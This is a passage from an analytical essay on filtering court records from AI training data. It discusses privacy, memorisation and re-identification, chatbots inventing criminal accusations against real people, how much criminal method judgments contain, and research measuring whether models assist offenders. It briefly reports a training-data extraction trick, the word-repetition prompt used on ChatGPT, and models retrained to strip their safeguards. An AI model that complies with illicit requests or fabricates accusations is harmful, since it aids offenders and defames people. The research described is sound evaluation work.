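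Lawyers may ask only when they have a good case, so a high success rate doesn't by itself prove that judges are careless, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge. But the reasoning in the orders is thin, which makes rubber-stamping the likelier explanation. The data are old and exclude criminal cases, where most accounts of criminal methods would be.

The study still helps show what has been left out of the public record, because it suggests that secrecy depends heavily on who asks for it. Three-quarters of the requests drew neither open opposition nor the other side's express support. In one example, a Montana court sealed evidence that Remington, a gun maker, knew one of its rifles could fire without anyone touching the trigger. Twelve years after that rifle shot one child, the same model killed a nine-year-old in the state. A company with lawyers can get a file sealed, but a witness merely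 mentioned in a file has no lawyer in the case and may not know the file exists. The public record therefore omits some information that people badly needed and includes some that no one considered removing.

### Court rules as a minimum for developers

Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers adopt the privacy rules of US courts as a minimum standard for all their training data. None of the five well-known pretraining projects they examined, including GPT-3 and the Pile, reported filtering out sensitive personal information. They argued that developers could borrow standards that judges and legislators had debated in public for decades instead of inventing their own, though they didn't claim that these standards were ideal.

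They first recommend removing the names of minors, dates of birth, and account and identity numbers, which almost every legal system removes. Developers should judge other sensitive information in context, as American courts do when they let someone who alleges a sexual assault sue under a pseudonym. As a stopgap, developers could let people ask for their information to be removed.

The proposal has a good answer to the argument that public information needs no protection. The law often treats another copy of a public fact as a further harm, and a training set is another copy. For example, a filer in a federal court must remove a birth date even if anyone can find it elsewhere. When courts do consider whether information is already public, as in some sealing decisions, other factors can outweigh that.

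The minimum standard, however, would change little in court records. These have already been redacted under those rules, so a developer would mostly catch the numbers and addresses that filers missed. The larger gains would come from ordinary web pages, which nobody has redacted. The standard would also leave a defendant's name next to the conviction, which for most people does more damage than an exposed birth year. A developer worried about that would need something closer to the German rule.

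Henderson and colleagues tested whether software could decide from context which names to hide. They used rulings from US immigration courts, which replace some people's names with pseudonyms. They masked the names in each paragraph and trained a small classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the court had used a pseudonym. It was right about 90% of the time on paragraphs that weren't used in training. The surrounding text therefore helps predict when courts think a name should be hidden, and a developer could run such a classifier on other documents to decide which names to mask.

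It is less clear that the developer should. Immigration rulings are narrow, and a classifier that works on asylum claims may fail on a fraud trial or a news article. It also learns to reproduce the courts' decisions, including their mistakes. The researchers note that courts apply the standards for sealing and pseudonyms inconsistently, and the later evidence on sealing makes this worry more serious. If a person's lawyer never thought to ask for a pseudonym, the classifier would classify that person as someone who didn't need one.

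### What models memorise about people

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce personal details it has memorised. They prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document.

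*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated passages appearing ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as passages appearing once. Court records repeat one another because later opinions cite a case by the defendant's name and lawyers attach old filings to new ones. A Social Security number may be in a single exhibit, while the link between a name and a crime appears in dozens of documents, so a model is more likely to reproduce the link.

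In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Nils Lukas and colleagues further trained separate versions of GPT-2 on three kinds of text, including judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They tried to extract personal details using only the models' outputs. Removing names and other identifiers from the text before training reduced the leaks but did not stop them, because the software missed some identifiers. With differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single sentence on the model, about 3% of the personal details still leaked.

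These figures don't measure the risk for today's chatbots. Giving a model extra training on one small collection probably makes it memorise more than a single pass through trillions of tokens would. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and Carlini and others later found that larger models memorise more of their training data. Safety training hides some of the memorised text without removing it. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data, some with personal details, by asking it to repeat one word forever.

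Filtering works best against this kind of harm, since a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. Simple pattern-matching would catch most Social Security numbers, which have a fixed form. Names are harder to filter because software misses some of them and lawyers need many of the others to refer to cases. Masking a name in the court record also achieves little if newspaper reports of the trial stay in the training data.

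### Identifying people in anonymised judgments

Anonymised judgments carry a different risk, which is that someone works out who "A" is. In 2019 Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter matched anonymised Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments about medicine prices against public data on drugs. They identified the medicine and the company in 84% of the cases they examined. The companies were in a small, well-documented market, so this result is weak evidence of how easily someone could identify the defendant in a typical burglary case.

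In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Alex Nyffenegger, Matthias Stürmer and Joel Niklaus tested whether language models could identify people in the same court's judgments and in Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. The models often identified the people in the biographies, but even the best ones rarely identified those in the judgments, and the researchers considered the risk of identification minimal in the vast majority of cases. This is probably because much else has been written about people with Wikipedia biographies, while most people in judgments are obscure.

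That result reassured courts that wanted to publish more, but it is now three years old. The researchers found that larger models did better, and models have improved a great deal since. Many can also search the web. If a judgment mentions a fire at a bakery in a small town, a model with a search tool could look for the local news report, as a determined journalist would.

Filtering court records wouldn't prevent people from being re-identified this way, because the user supplies the judgment and the identifying facts come from the news or social media. A developer who masks names in American court records would be creating the kind of text that Vokinger and Mühlematter worked with. Courts would protect people better by removing identifying details such as the bakery as well as the name, which French law already allows.

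### Records expunged after training

In Germany, virtually all criminal records are sealed automatically after a set time. Henderson and colleagues note that courts have fined people for publicising someone's criminal history after that. Canada lets many people have their records closed after a period of good behaviour. US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, but many states allow it. In 2018, Pennsylvania became the first state to pass a law sealing some old records automatically, and other states have followed.

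Expungement was hard to enforce even before language models, because background-check companies kept copies of records that the courts had since closed. A court could at least order a company to correct its database, but a trained model doesn't store each record as a separate entry that can be corrected.

When a developer assembles training data, a conviction that a court will expunge five years later is still an ordinary public record, and a filter cannot distinguish it from other convictions by its text. To protect the person convicted, the developer would have to treat every similar record as if it might be expunged, for instance by masking the names of all defendants convicted of minor offences. That would protect many people, but it would also hide some names that the public has good reason to know, such as that of a police officer with several assault convictions.

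Developers regularly train new models, so a cheaper partial remedy would be to download a fresh copy of the court records each time instead of reusing one from years before. Cases sealed in the meantime would then be left out of the next model's training data, provided that the archive supplying the records had removed them too. Old open datasets limit this remedy, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after its publisher has corrected it.

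### False accusations

A model can also generate accusations of crimes that never happened. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the accuracy requirement of European data protection law. By then ChatGPT could search the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story.

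Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser and an escaped psychiatric patient, and gave out his address and phone number. Bernklau went to the police, but prosecutors declined to act because no person had made the statements. Copilot most likely mixed him up with the people he had written about because his byline appeared on many articles about such crimes.

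The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist in 2023. The journalist had asked about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT replied that the case accused Walters of embezzling the group's money, though the suit had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. It also found that Walters had shown neither negligence by OpenAI nor any damage.

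Filtering court records from the training data would probably have prevented none of the three. No court record linked Holmen to a murder, so there was nothing to remove. ChatGPT seems to have had little or no information about him and to have invented the sort of story that often follows a name in the news. In Bernklau's case the source was journalism. Copilot searches the web and summarises what it finds, so the error may have arisen when it read the articles rather than in training. In the Walters case, ChatGPT accurately summarised passages from the legal complaint when the journalist pasted them in. It invented the embezzlement after he gave it only a link to the document, which it could not open.

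In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a factual question more reliably when more of their training documents mention both the subject and the answer. If a person appears in only one document, a model may learn that their name is connected to a crime without learning what the connection is.

A filter could prevent some false accusations. If two people share a name and only one has a conviction, masking that name in the judgment would remove one source of confusion. A filing can also contain an allegation that the court later rejected, and a model trained on it might repeat the allegation as fact. Training on opinions but not filings would reduce that risk.

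Removing the opinions as well could make matters worse. Suppose newspapers cover a nurse's arrest for theft, and two years later an appeal court clears the nurse in a judgment nobody reports. A developer who filters out court records but keeps the news would train the model on the accusation without the acquittal.

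## How much criminal method judgments contain

The first premise of the argument about methods is that court records contain usable procedural detail. Redaction leaves descriptions of crimes in the public record, so whether the premise holds depends on what judges and lawyers write. They nearly always say something about how the offender committed the crime, but much less often include enough detail for a reader to repeat it.

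### Why judges describe methods

The law defines most offences by what the offender did. To convict someone of fraud, a court usually has to find that the person deceived somebody, and it can't explain that finding without describing the deception. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025) explains that a guilty verdict in Slovakia contains a passage on when, where and how the offender acted, and with what result. The passage must also distinguish the act from any other act, because the state may not try anyone twice for the same act.

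Judges also need detail to set a sentence. Suppose two employees each steal £10,000, one by pocketing cash left on a counter and the other by forging invoices for two years. A judge who gives the forger a longer sentence has to describe the planning that justifies it. Disputes between experts add detail too. If two accountants disagree about where the money went, the judge has to explain the bookkeeping well enough to show why one of them is right, and this may be the most technical part of the judgment.

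The amount of detail varies with the type of document. A judge who tries a case without a jury has to set out the facts. American juries give no reasons, so much of the criminal case law in the bulk collections comes from appeals, where judges need only the facts that bear on the disputed point. An appeal over a search warrant may cover the crime in a paragraph, while an appeal over whether the evidence proved a conspiracy may go through the scheme payment by payment. Exhibits are not limited to such facts and can include the defendant's own notes or a manual that police found in the defendant's flat.

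### A scale of procedural detail

The phrase "describes how the crime was done" can mean very different things. The scale below lists four of these meanings, using an invented case in which a gardener wins a village prize with a pumpkin someone else grew.

| Level | What the text provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | The offence | The defendant obtained a £200 prize by fraud. |
| Narrating | What happened, when and with what result | On 3 September he bought a pumpkin from a farm, entered it in the show as his own and won £200. |
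| Explaining | Why the method worked | The organisers asked only for a signed form, and nobody visited the entrants' gardens. |
| Instructing | Steps that a reader could repeat, with the materials, quantities and timing | A page on which variety to buy, when to collect it, how to keep the stem fresh and what to tell the steward. |

A judgment can be very precise and still only narrate the crime. Bendová and colleagues reproduce a Slovak verdict on the theft of razors and toiletries from a shop in Bratislava. It lists the goods by brand and price, to a total of €356.54, and gives the time to within a few minutes. But it describes the method in a single clause: the thief put everything in a plastic bag and walked past the checkout. The court needed the prices to establish the damage, but had no reason to describe the method in more detail.

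How far up the scale a text must be before a reader can use it depends on the crime. Anyone who reads the explanation of the pumpkin fraud could repeat the fraud, since the remaining steps are obvious. But a judgment can explain the whole process of making an illegal drug without enabling a reader to make it, because the chemistry depends on quantities and conditions that the court had no need to record. Premise 1 is therefore easier to satisfy for simple deceptions than for technical crimes, although a reader would have the most to learn about technical crimes.

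### Offence descriptions in Slovak verdicts

Bendová and colleagues wanted to collect descriptions of offences for research on sentencing, because official statistics record little more than the section of the criminal code. They obtained 112,864 of the 126,795 criminal verdicts that Slovak courts issued between 2018 and 2022, and tried several ways of extracting the descriptions.

Their baseline program looked for a few stock phrases, such as "is found guilty that". They tested it on 400 verdicts in which law students had marked the passage by hand. It reproduced the students' selection, to within 5% of the characters, in only 34.5% of cases, mainly because Slovak courts often put spaces between the letters of such phrases. A program that allowed for this matched the students in 89.5% of cases, and the language model Gemini Flash 2.0 did so in 91.75%.

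Almost every conviction in the sample contains a description of the offence that software can find. The model's extracts averaged 1,257 characters, or roughly 200 words, from judgments that averaged 4,083 characters. An extract of that length can hold a compact narrative of an offence but is short for a set of instructions. The figures measure how well software locates the passages, not what a reader could learn from them. They also depend on a formula in Slovak judgments that American judges don't use.

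In a follow-up study, *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 200 descriptions of drunk driving and 200 of driving while banned into structured data. For drunk driving, a model proposed between 30 and 39 kinds of recurring detail, depending on the settings. Legal researchers then wrote their own list, with instructions for the model. After they revised both, the share of values that the model extracted correctly rose from 52% to 70%.

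The details in the drink-driving verdicts include the date, the vehicle, the type of road, the testing device and the alcohol reading. One verdict records the time of a breath test to the second. These facts prove the offence and tie it to one occasion, and none of them would help anyone drive drunk. Driving offences are an easy case because they involve hardly any method, and fraud verdicts might look quite different.

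### Crime scripts

Criminologists have used court records to write crime scripts, which are ordered accounts of how offenders carry out a type of crime, from preparation to aftermath. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994, borrowing from psychologists who had described how people know what to do in familiar situations. Their standard example was a restaurant, where people go in, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish wanted to use scripts to prevent crime, since each step is a point where someone might interrupt the offender.

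*Crime Script Analysis of Drug Manufacturing in Clandestine Laboratories* (Chiu, Leclerc and Townsley, 2011) draws a seven-stage script of the manufacturing process from 25 court cases. It concludes that measures aimed at locations, chemicals and equipment might disrupt the process most. The script is far less detailed than a recipe, but police and chemical suppliers can use it to decide where to look.

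*Crime script analysis of drug importation into Australia* (2023) covers people who bought drugs from abroad through online markets. The researchers found 87 cases in a free legal database. After they removed duplicates, irrelevant cases and some that contained too little about what the offender had done, 18 sentencing transcripts remained. From these they built a script with five steps: preparation, access, purchasing, receiving and storage. The script then splits into three tracks, for selling online, selling in person and personal use.

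Most of this script is narration, with counts of how many offenders took each step. The transcripts identify the means of payment in only 11 of the 18 cases, though every buyer must have paid somehow. The researchers also could not tell exactly how offenders had obtained false identity documents, or whether they had used their own names when renting delivery addresses. A judge does not need to settle either point to sentence an importer.

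The researchers filled gaps in some transcripts with details from others. This is the best available evidence for the worry that a model could combine scattered accounts into a fuller one, although the combined account here still falls well short of instructions. But the researchers were looking for places to intervene and had no reason to print every detail they found, so a published script shows only the minimum that the cases contain, and some judgments may contain more.

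### Test questions made from Chinese judgments

In *FINSAFETYBENCH*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with financial crime. They collected public Chinese judgments on offences such as bribery, tax evasion and money laundering because they thought that questions invented by a model would be repetitive and unrealistic.

A language model first summarised each judgment, keeping the pattern of criminal behaviour and the laws involved. People checked the summaries, and a second model rewrote them as requests a user might type. The researchers put these requests to a third model and kept only those it consistently refused. Finance students then checked that each request was harmful and correctly labelled, in both Chinese and English. These requests and ethics cases adapted from mock exams for financial analysts made up 1,201 items, and the researchers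 added 680 from existing datasets.

Hou and colleagues chose judgments partly because they describe in detail what offenders did, and the descriptions were good enough to produce believable requests in 11 categories of crime. This is some evidence for premise 1, but a request needs much less detail than an answer. For example, writing "How could I enter a pumpkin I didn't grow?" requires only an account of the fraud. The refusals don't show that the judgments were dangerous, since a model may refuse because of what the user wants to do, even if the request contains nothing useful.

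### A judgment that quotes a murder manual

The clearest example of instructions in a judgment comes from a civil case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following many of the instructions in a manual for hired killers that he had bought by mail order. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin. For the purposes of the hearing, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book, but argued that the constitutional protection of free speech still defeated the claim. A federal appeal court disagreed and sent the case back for trial.

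Judge Luttig begins the opinion with long excerpts from the manual, then compares its advice with what the killer did. The court had a reason to quote it, because the ruling depended on whether the book argued for crime in the abstract or taught someone how to commit it. Without examples, a reader would have to take the judges' word on that question.

A footnote in Luttig's opinion explains that the excerpts are a small fraction of the 130-page book and that the court left out parts of them "to minimize the danger to the public". In several places a bracketed note replaces the instructions. Judges rarely cut details of a method from their own opinions for public safety, as the court did here. Some of what remains still reaches the top of the scale.

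The parties had also filed the entire manual as an exhibit because the case was about it. The case file therefore held the complete manual as well as the edited selection that the judges had considered with the public in mind. The case predates routine electronic filing, so the exhibit is probably still on paper. But a similar exhibit filed today could be posted on an electronic docket and copied into a bulk archive, which is a good reason to examine exhibits separately from opinions.

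This opinion is a poor guide to others, because the court called the case "unique in the law" and most judges never have to decide whether a set of instructions is detailed enough. But it shows that an appeal judgment can contain instructions, so a developer can't assume that leaving out exhibits would remove all of them.

### Judgments as dual-use text

A description of a crime is dual-use text, meaning it serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone do harm. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh compares this material to knives, alcohol and video recorders. Whoever supplies such text usually can't tell which users will misuse it, and a ban would stop the lawful uses too.

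He argues that information can be more dangerous than encouragement. Other people can counter encouragement by urging against the crime, but once someone who already wants to commit it learns how, no counterargument can take that knowledge away.

Much of what Volokh says about the value of such speech applies to judgments. An account of a common scam warns possible victims, and an account of a security flaw shows a company what to fix and may embarrass it into doing so. Details also let the public judge whether a law or a police force is working, and people trust a specific account more because experts can check it. A sentence explaining why nobody noticed forged invoices is useful to an auditor for the same reason it is useful to a bookkeeper planning to forge some, so a developer who masked it would take it from both.

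Volokh also says that information helps criminals more if it is detailed, if it isn't obvious and if few other sources have it. Reliability matters too, because a person following dangerous instructions wants to trust them. Judgments are a reliable source on what the defendant did, since a court has tried the case or at least scrutinized the evidence, but the court hasn't tested whether the method would work for anyone else.

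His distinction between general and particular knowledge applies to both reasons for filtering. How to grow cannabis is general knowledge, so removing it from some websites achieves little while others still have it. A witness's name or a computer password is particular knowledge that may exist in only a few places, so suppressing it is more likely to work. By this reasoning, a filter is more likely to protect the people named in court records than to keep methods from offenders.

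Volokh would let the law restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in only three situations: when the speaker tells a few people who are likely to use it for crime, when the information has almost no lawful use, or when it could contribute to an extraordinary harm such as a nuclear or biological attack. Ordinary published judgments fit none of these. However, Volokh was asking what the government may punish, and he expressly set aside what a publisher ought to print. A developer who leaves a passage out of a training set punishes no one, and so can use Volokh's criteria for what helps criminals without adopting his high threshold for legal restrictions.

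### Failed offenders and old methods

One objection to premise 1 is that criminal judgments are mostly about people who got caught, so a reader who copied them would be learning from failures. The Australian researchers acknowledge that their transcripts cover only convicted offenders. They found that people who made more purchases also took more precautions, but they couldn't rule out that other careful buyers had never reached court. In a survey they cite, 88% of buyers said their latest order had arrived without interception, so the transcripts describe an unlucky or unusual minority.

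But a method that ended in an arrest may have worked before. All but one of the offenders in the 18 cases had bought drugs more than once. One had made 137 purchases, and the others averaged about four. Likewise, an embezzler may steal for ten years before an audit, and the judgment will describe a method that worked for nearly all of that time.

The methods described in judgments are also often years old. A case can take years to reach trial and longer to reach appeal, and the American collections go back centuries. Methods that depend on a particular product or website go out of date quickly. The Australian researchers, for example, expect online markets to adopt new networks and currencies, which would make parts of their script outdated. Methods that exploit trust last much longer. For example, some offices still have the same person approve and pay invoices.

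Defenders of the premise can also reply that a judgment shows what gave the offender away. Volokh notes that explanations of how the police catch criminals can help other investigators, but that criminals can also learn from them which mistakes to avoid. Crime-script researchers value interrupted crimes because the point of failure shows where prevention might work, but an offender could use the same passage to learn what to do differently.

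This reply is right in principle, but it depends on judgments explaining how offenders were caught, and many don't. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did, but they don't always have to say how the police became suspicious. In the drunk-driving verdicts, the reason for the police check was among the hardest details to recover. The model that Knap and colleagues used classified it correctly only 16% of the time, and the law students often disagreed about it. This was partly because the categories overlapped, so the 16% figure doesn't measure how often verdicts omit the reason. Even a clear explanation reveals only one way to get caught, and an offender who avoids that mistake may make another.

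The reply is most convincing for long-running frauds inside organisations, where a judgment may explain both the gap in the controls and the check that finally exposed the fraud. Readers would learn little from either the method or the arrest in thefts like the one in Bratislava. No published study appears to have rated a large sample of judgments by how much procedural detail they contain, so it is unclear how common the worrying cases are. Finding the passages would be cheap, at least in Slovakia, where Bendová and colleagues put the cost of extraction at about 49 US cents per thousand decisions, but paying people who understand the crimes to read them would be expensive.

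## Does case-law text help offenders?

Some judgments explain a criminal method clearly enough for a reader to use. This matters for filtering only if a model trained on the judgments can pass the method on (premise 2) and the offender gains something from it (premise 3). There is good evidence that models often help with requests based on real crimes, but very little evidence that they learned how from court records or that their help makes anyone more likely to succeed.

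### Uplift as a difference between two chances

Uplift compares two chances of success for the same person attempting the same crime:

uplift = (chance with a model trained on court records) − (chance with the best alternative)

The best alternative to a model trained on court records is a model trained without them, plus web search and the records themselves, which stay on the courts' websites whatever a developer does. A person can use web search and the records with either model, so only the training data differ.

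Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone asks a chatbot 100 questions about how to cheat at vegetable shows, and it answers 80. Fifty of the answers amount to buying a pumpkin and claiming to have grown it, and another 25 repeat advice from gardening forums. Only five contain anything that a cheat would struggle to find, so the total of 80 is less alarming than it sounds. Now suppose that large groups of novices try to cheat at a show, each group with different help.

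| Help available | Share who win undetected |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Web search and court records | 28% |
| The same, plus a model trained without court records | 30% |
| The same, plus a model trained on court records | 31% |

The uplift from training on court records is one percentage point, or ten extra successes for every 1,000 cheats. The difference between the bottom and top rows is 21 points, most of which comes from web search. The difference between the bottom and second rows is three points, which is the uplift from having the model at all. A trial that compares people with and without a chatbot measures this three-point difference, so it gives a rough upper limit on what court records could contribute, as long as a model trained without them leaves people no worse off than web search alone.

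Even a one-point increase in the chance of success could matter if enough people attempt the crime. The formula also leaves out people who attempt it only because a chatbot made it look easy, since they increase the number of attempts rather than the chance that each one succeeds.

### Knowledge, willingness, usability and added help

A model has learned a method if its training gave it enough information to produce it. Whether it will state the method depends largely on its safety training. An answer is usable if it is correct and specific enough to follow, and it adds something only if the user could not easily have got the same help elsewhere.

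A model often has some of these properties without the others. A large model may be able to explain how a fraud works but refuse to, while a small one may comply and get it wrong. Another might accurately describe a scam that banks already explain to their customers. Filtering changes a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to answer, which is the target of refusal training. Only added help counts as uplift, but it is the hardest of the four properties to measure, so most studies measure willingness instead.

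### Requests built from real judgments

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses court judgments to test how readily models help with crime. Its benchmark, EVIL, contains 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. Of these requests, 2,842 are based on Chinese judgments from an official website and 2,905 on American judgments, mainly from the Caselaw Access Project.

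The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the facts of each judgment as an anonymous first-person account. It then added a question based on one of 25 purposes, such as preparing tools, that legal experts had listed for each country. People checked 300 requests from each country and found that over 90% were unlawful, coherent and faithful to the case. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer gave help, and its verdicts matched human raters' more than 96% of the time.

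The table shows the share of requests each model helped with, which is 100% minus the figure Wang and colleagues report. They ran two of the ten models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Helped, Chinese cases | Helped, US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-3 (8B), reasoning | 24% | 56% |
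| Qwen-3 (8B) | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 32% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 41% |
| o3-mini | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 47% |
| Mistral-3.1 (24B) | 67% | 54% |
| Magistral (24B) | 85% | 75% |

The models helped more often with common but less extreme offences. On average, they helped with more than 40% of requests about drug offences, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling in both countries, and with more than half of those about harbouring offenders. They helped less often with violent crime. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also gave more help when the original offender had received a short sentence.

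A newer benchmark, *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a related pattern without using court judgments. It tested 16 models with 630 questions on 76 types of crime, based mainly on Californian law, and their safeguards were weaker for crimes against society than for crimes against individuals.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn about crime largely from news and encyclopedias, which concentrate on violent cases, and so develop weaker safeguards against ordinary ones, but they didn't test this. If they are right, filtering out case law could make the problem worse, because judgments are among the few sources that cover ordinary crime in bulk. Further training on existing safety datasets didn't reliably help the two models they tried it on. In some tests, one common method made both models more likely to assist, and another method brought little overall improvement.

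EVIL measures only willingness to help, because GPT-4o judged whether an answer gave assistance, not whether the assistance was correct or went beyond what a search would find. Some requests ask for an excuse after the crime, such as a false claim of self-defence, and the models helped with these more often than with requests for help committing the crime. The overall rates therefore overstate how often the models explained how to commit a crime.

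The results also don't show whether any answer drew on court text. Each request already contains the facts of a case, so a model could work from those and its general knowledge. Wang and colleagues had no version of GPT-4o trained without case law to compare with the ordinary one. Newer models have superseded all ten, so the rates describe the models of early to mid 2025.

### Fraud advice compared with web search

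Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute came closer to measuring added help in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). They tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives, producing 20,088 evaluations. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote conversations of 12 questions each that followed a fraudster from planning to expansion.

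A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 6 on whether it gave the fraudster ready-to-use material and, separately, on whether it improved on a web search. On the second scale, a 2 meant the information was no better than basic search results.

On the ready-to-use scale, 88.5% of the answers were refusals or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a fraudster could use the material immediately. On the web-search scale, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. About a quarter scored 3, meaning they organised information more efficiently than a person searching by hand. Another 7.5% scored 4 or more because they gave detailed guidance usually found only in specialist communities.

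The results for two "uncensored" models help separate how readily a model complies from how much its answers add to a web search. Both were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and someone had retrained them to remove their safeguards. They produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, four times the overall rate. But only 10.7% of their answers scored 4 or more for improving on a web search, not far above the overall 7.5%. Removing the refusals made the models much more likely to comply but didn't give them much rare knowledge. Both were fairly small, though, and a larger model might have provided more of it.

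Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fraudsters little help unless someone made a serious effort to get around the safeguards, which they did not test. They also acknowledge that nobody ran the web searches, so the comparison rests on experts' views of what a search would turn up. The grader may also have given some high scores by mistake. Like EVIL, the study can't show whether any of the advice came from court records.

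### Trials with novices

The most convincing way to measure uplift is to give one group a model, give another the best alternative, and compare how often each group succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

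On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four participants with models succeeded (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so models could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

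The trial was too small for such a hard process. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Since so few did, they had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. Measuring how far each person got was more informative. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

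Several features of the trial would suit a study of court records. The comparison group had a realistic alternative, the participants did the work rather than just answering questions about it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance. They also tracked partial progress. With only nine successes, they would have learned little otherwise.

The laboratory results may not carry over to fraud or theft. Much laboratory work requires manual skill that a model can't supply, but many frauds consist largely of writing, which a model can do itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study had just 57 participants and did not assign all of them at random, but the gap is much larger than any in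 the laboratory trial. If fraud resembles these tasks, the laboratory result understates the danger.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Most people could attempt a simple fraud without instruction, so they have less to gain from a model than someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Burglary depends on opportunity and nerve, and text provides little of either. The laboratory participants could also try each task as often as they liked, while a burglar's first mistake may lead to arrest.

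Neither study varied the models' training data. Their results concern access to a model as a whole, the equivalent of the three points in the vegetable-show example, so they can't show how much any one kind of training text contributed.

### Does a model add something by combining cases?

A model might help offenders even if no single judgment contains anything secret, because few people have the patience to read thousands of them. Finding a method in case law takes some legal vocabulary, and most results are useless, as the Australian crime script researchers found. A model could do this search in seconds. It could also translate a Slovak verdict, turn legal prose into plain steps and adapt them to the user's own workplace. In the fraud study, the quarter of answers that scored 3 on the web-search scale gave roughly this sort of help. Someone who would have given up after an evening of reading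 judgments might persist if they only had to ask a model one question.

But gathering, translating and adapting are general skills that a model learns from all kinds of text. A model that had never seen a judgment in training could still summarise fifty of them if the user pasted them in or a search tool found them. The help this gives offenders may be a good reason to worry about models, but it does not come from training on court records, so filtering them out would not remove it.

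Training on the records does save the user a step. Someone who asks a chatbot about a fraud need not know that the answer is in case law, and a model running offline on a laptop can't look anything up. But this helps only if the model has learned the method. Kandpal and colleagues found that models learn a fact less reliably when few training documents mention it, and the same probably applies to methods. A model may never properly learn a method described in one obscure judgment. A method that appears in hundreds of judgments is probably also described in newspapers, audit manuals and banks' warnings to customers.

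The claim that case-law text helps offenders is most plausible for methods that are common in case law but rare elsewhere. Thefts by employees of small organisations might be an example, since courts hear many such cases and newspapers explain few of them in detail. Nobody seems to have measured how many such methods there are.

A combined account can also be wrong. A model might join the start of a fraud from one country to the end of a fraud from another, where the banks work differently. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. A novice fraudster would find it just as hard to spot a mistake.

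### Offenders who have used court records

Criminals used court records long before chatbots existed, but nearly all the documented cases involve facts about particular people. In one of two Ohio cases, two people searched the Franklin County Municipal Court's website in 2006 and 2007 for personal details, which they used to take over existing bank accounts and open new ones, according to the Justice Department (2010). The department later announced that a court had sentenced one of them to two and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay about $25,000.

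The other case involved the court clerk's website in Hamilton County. A woman who worked with seven others stole 100 identities and nearly $500,000 and was sentenced to 13 years, according to a local news report shared by Dissent (2006) in *13-Year Sentence In Website I.D. Theft Case*. The clerk had already announced in 2004 the removal of more than 320,000 documents from the site to combat identity theft, according to a news report quoted by TeachPrivacy.

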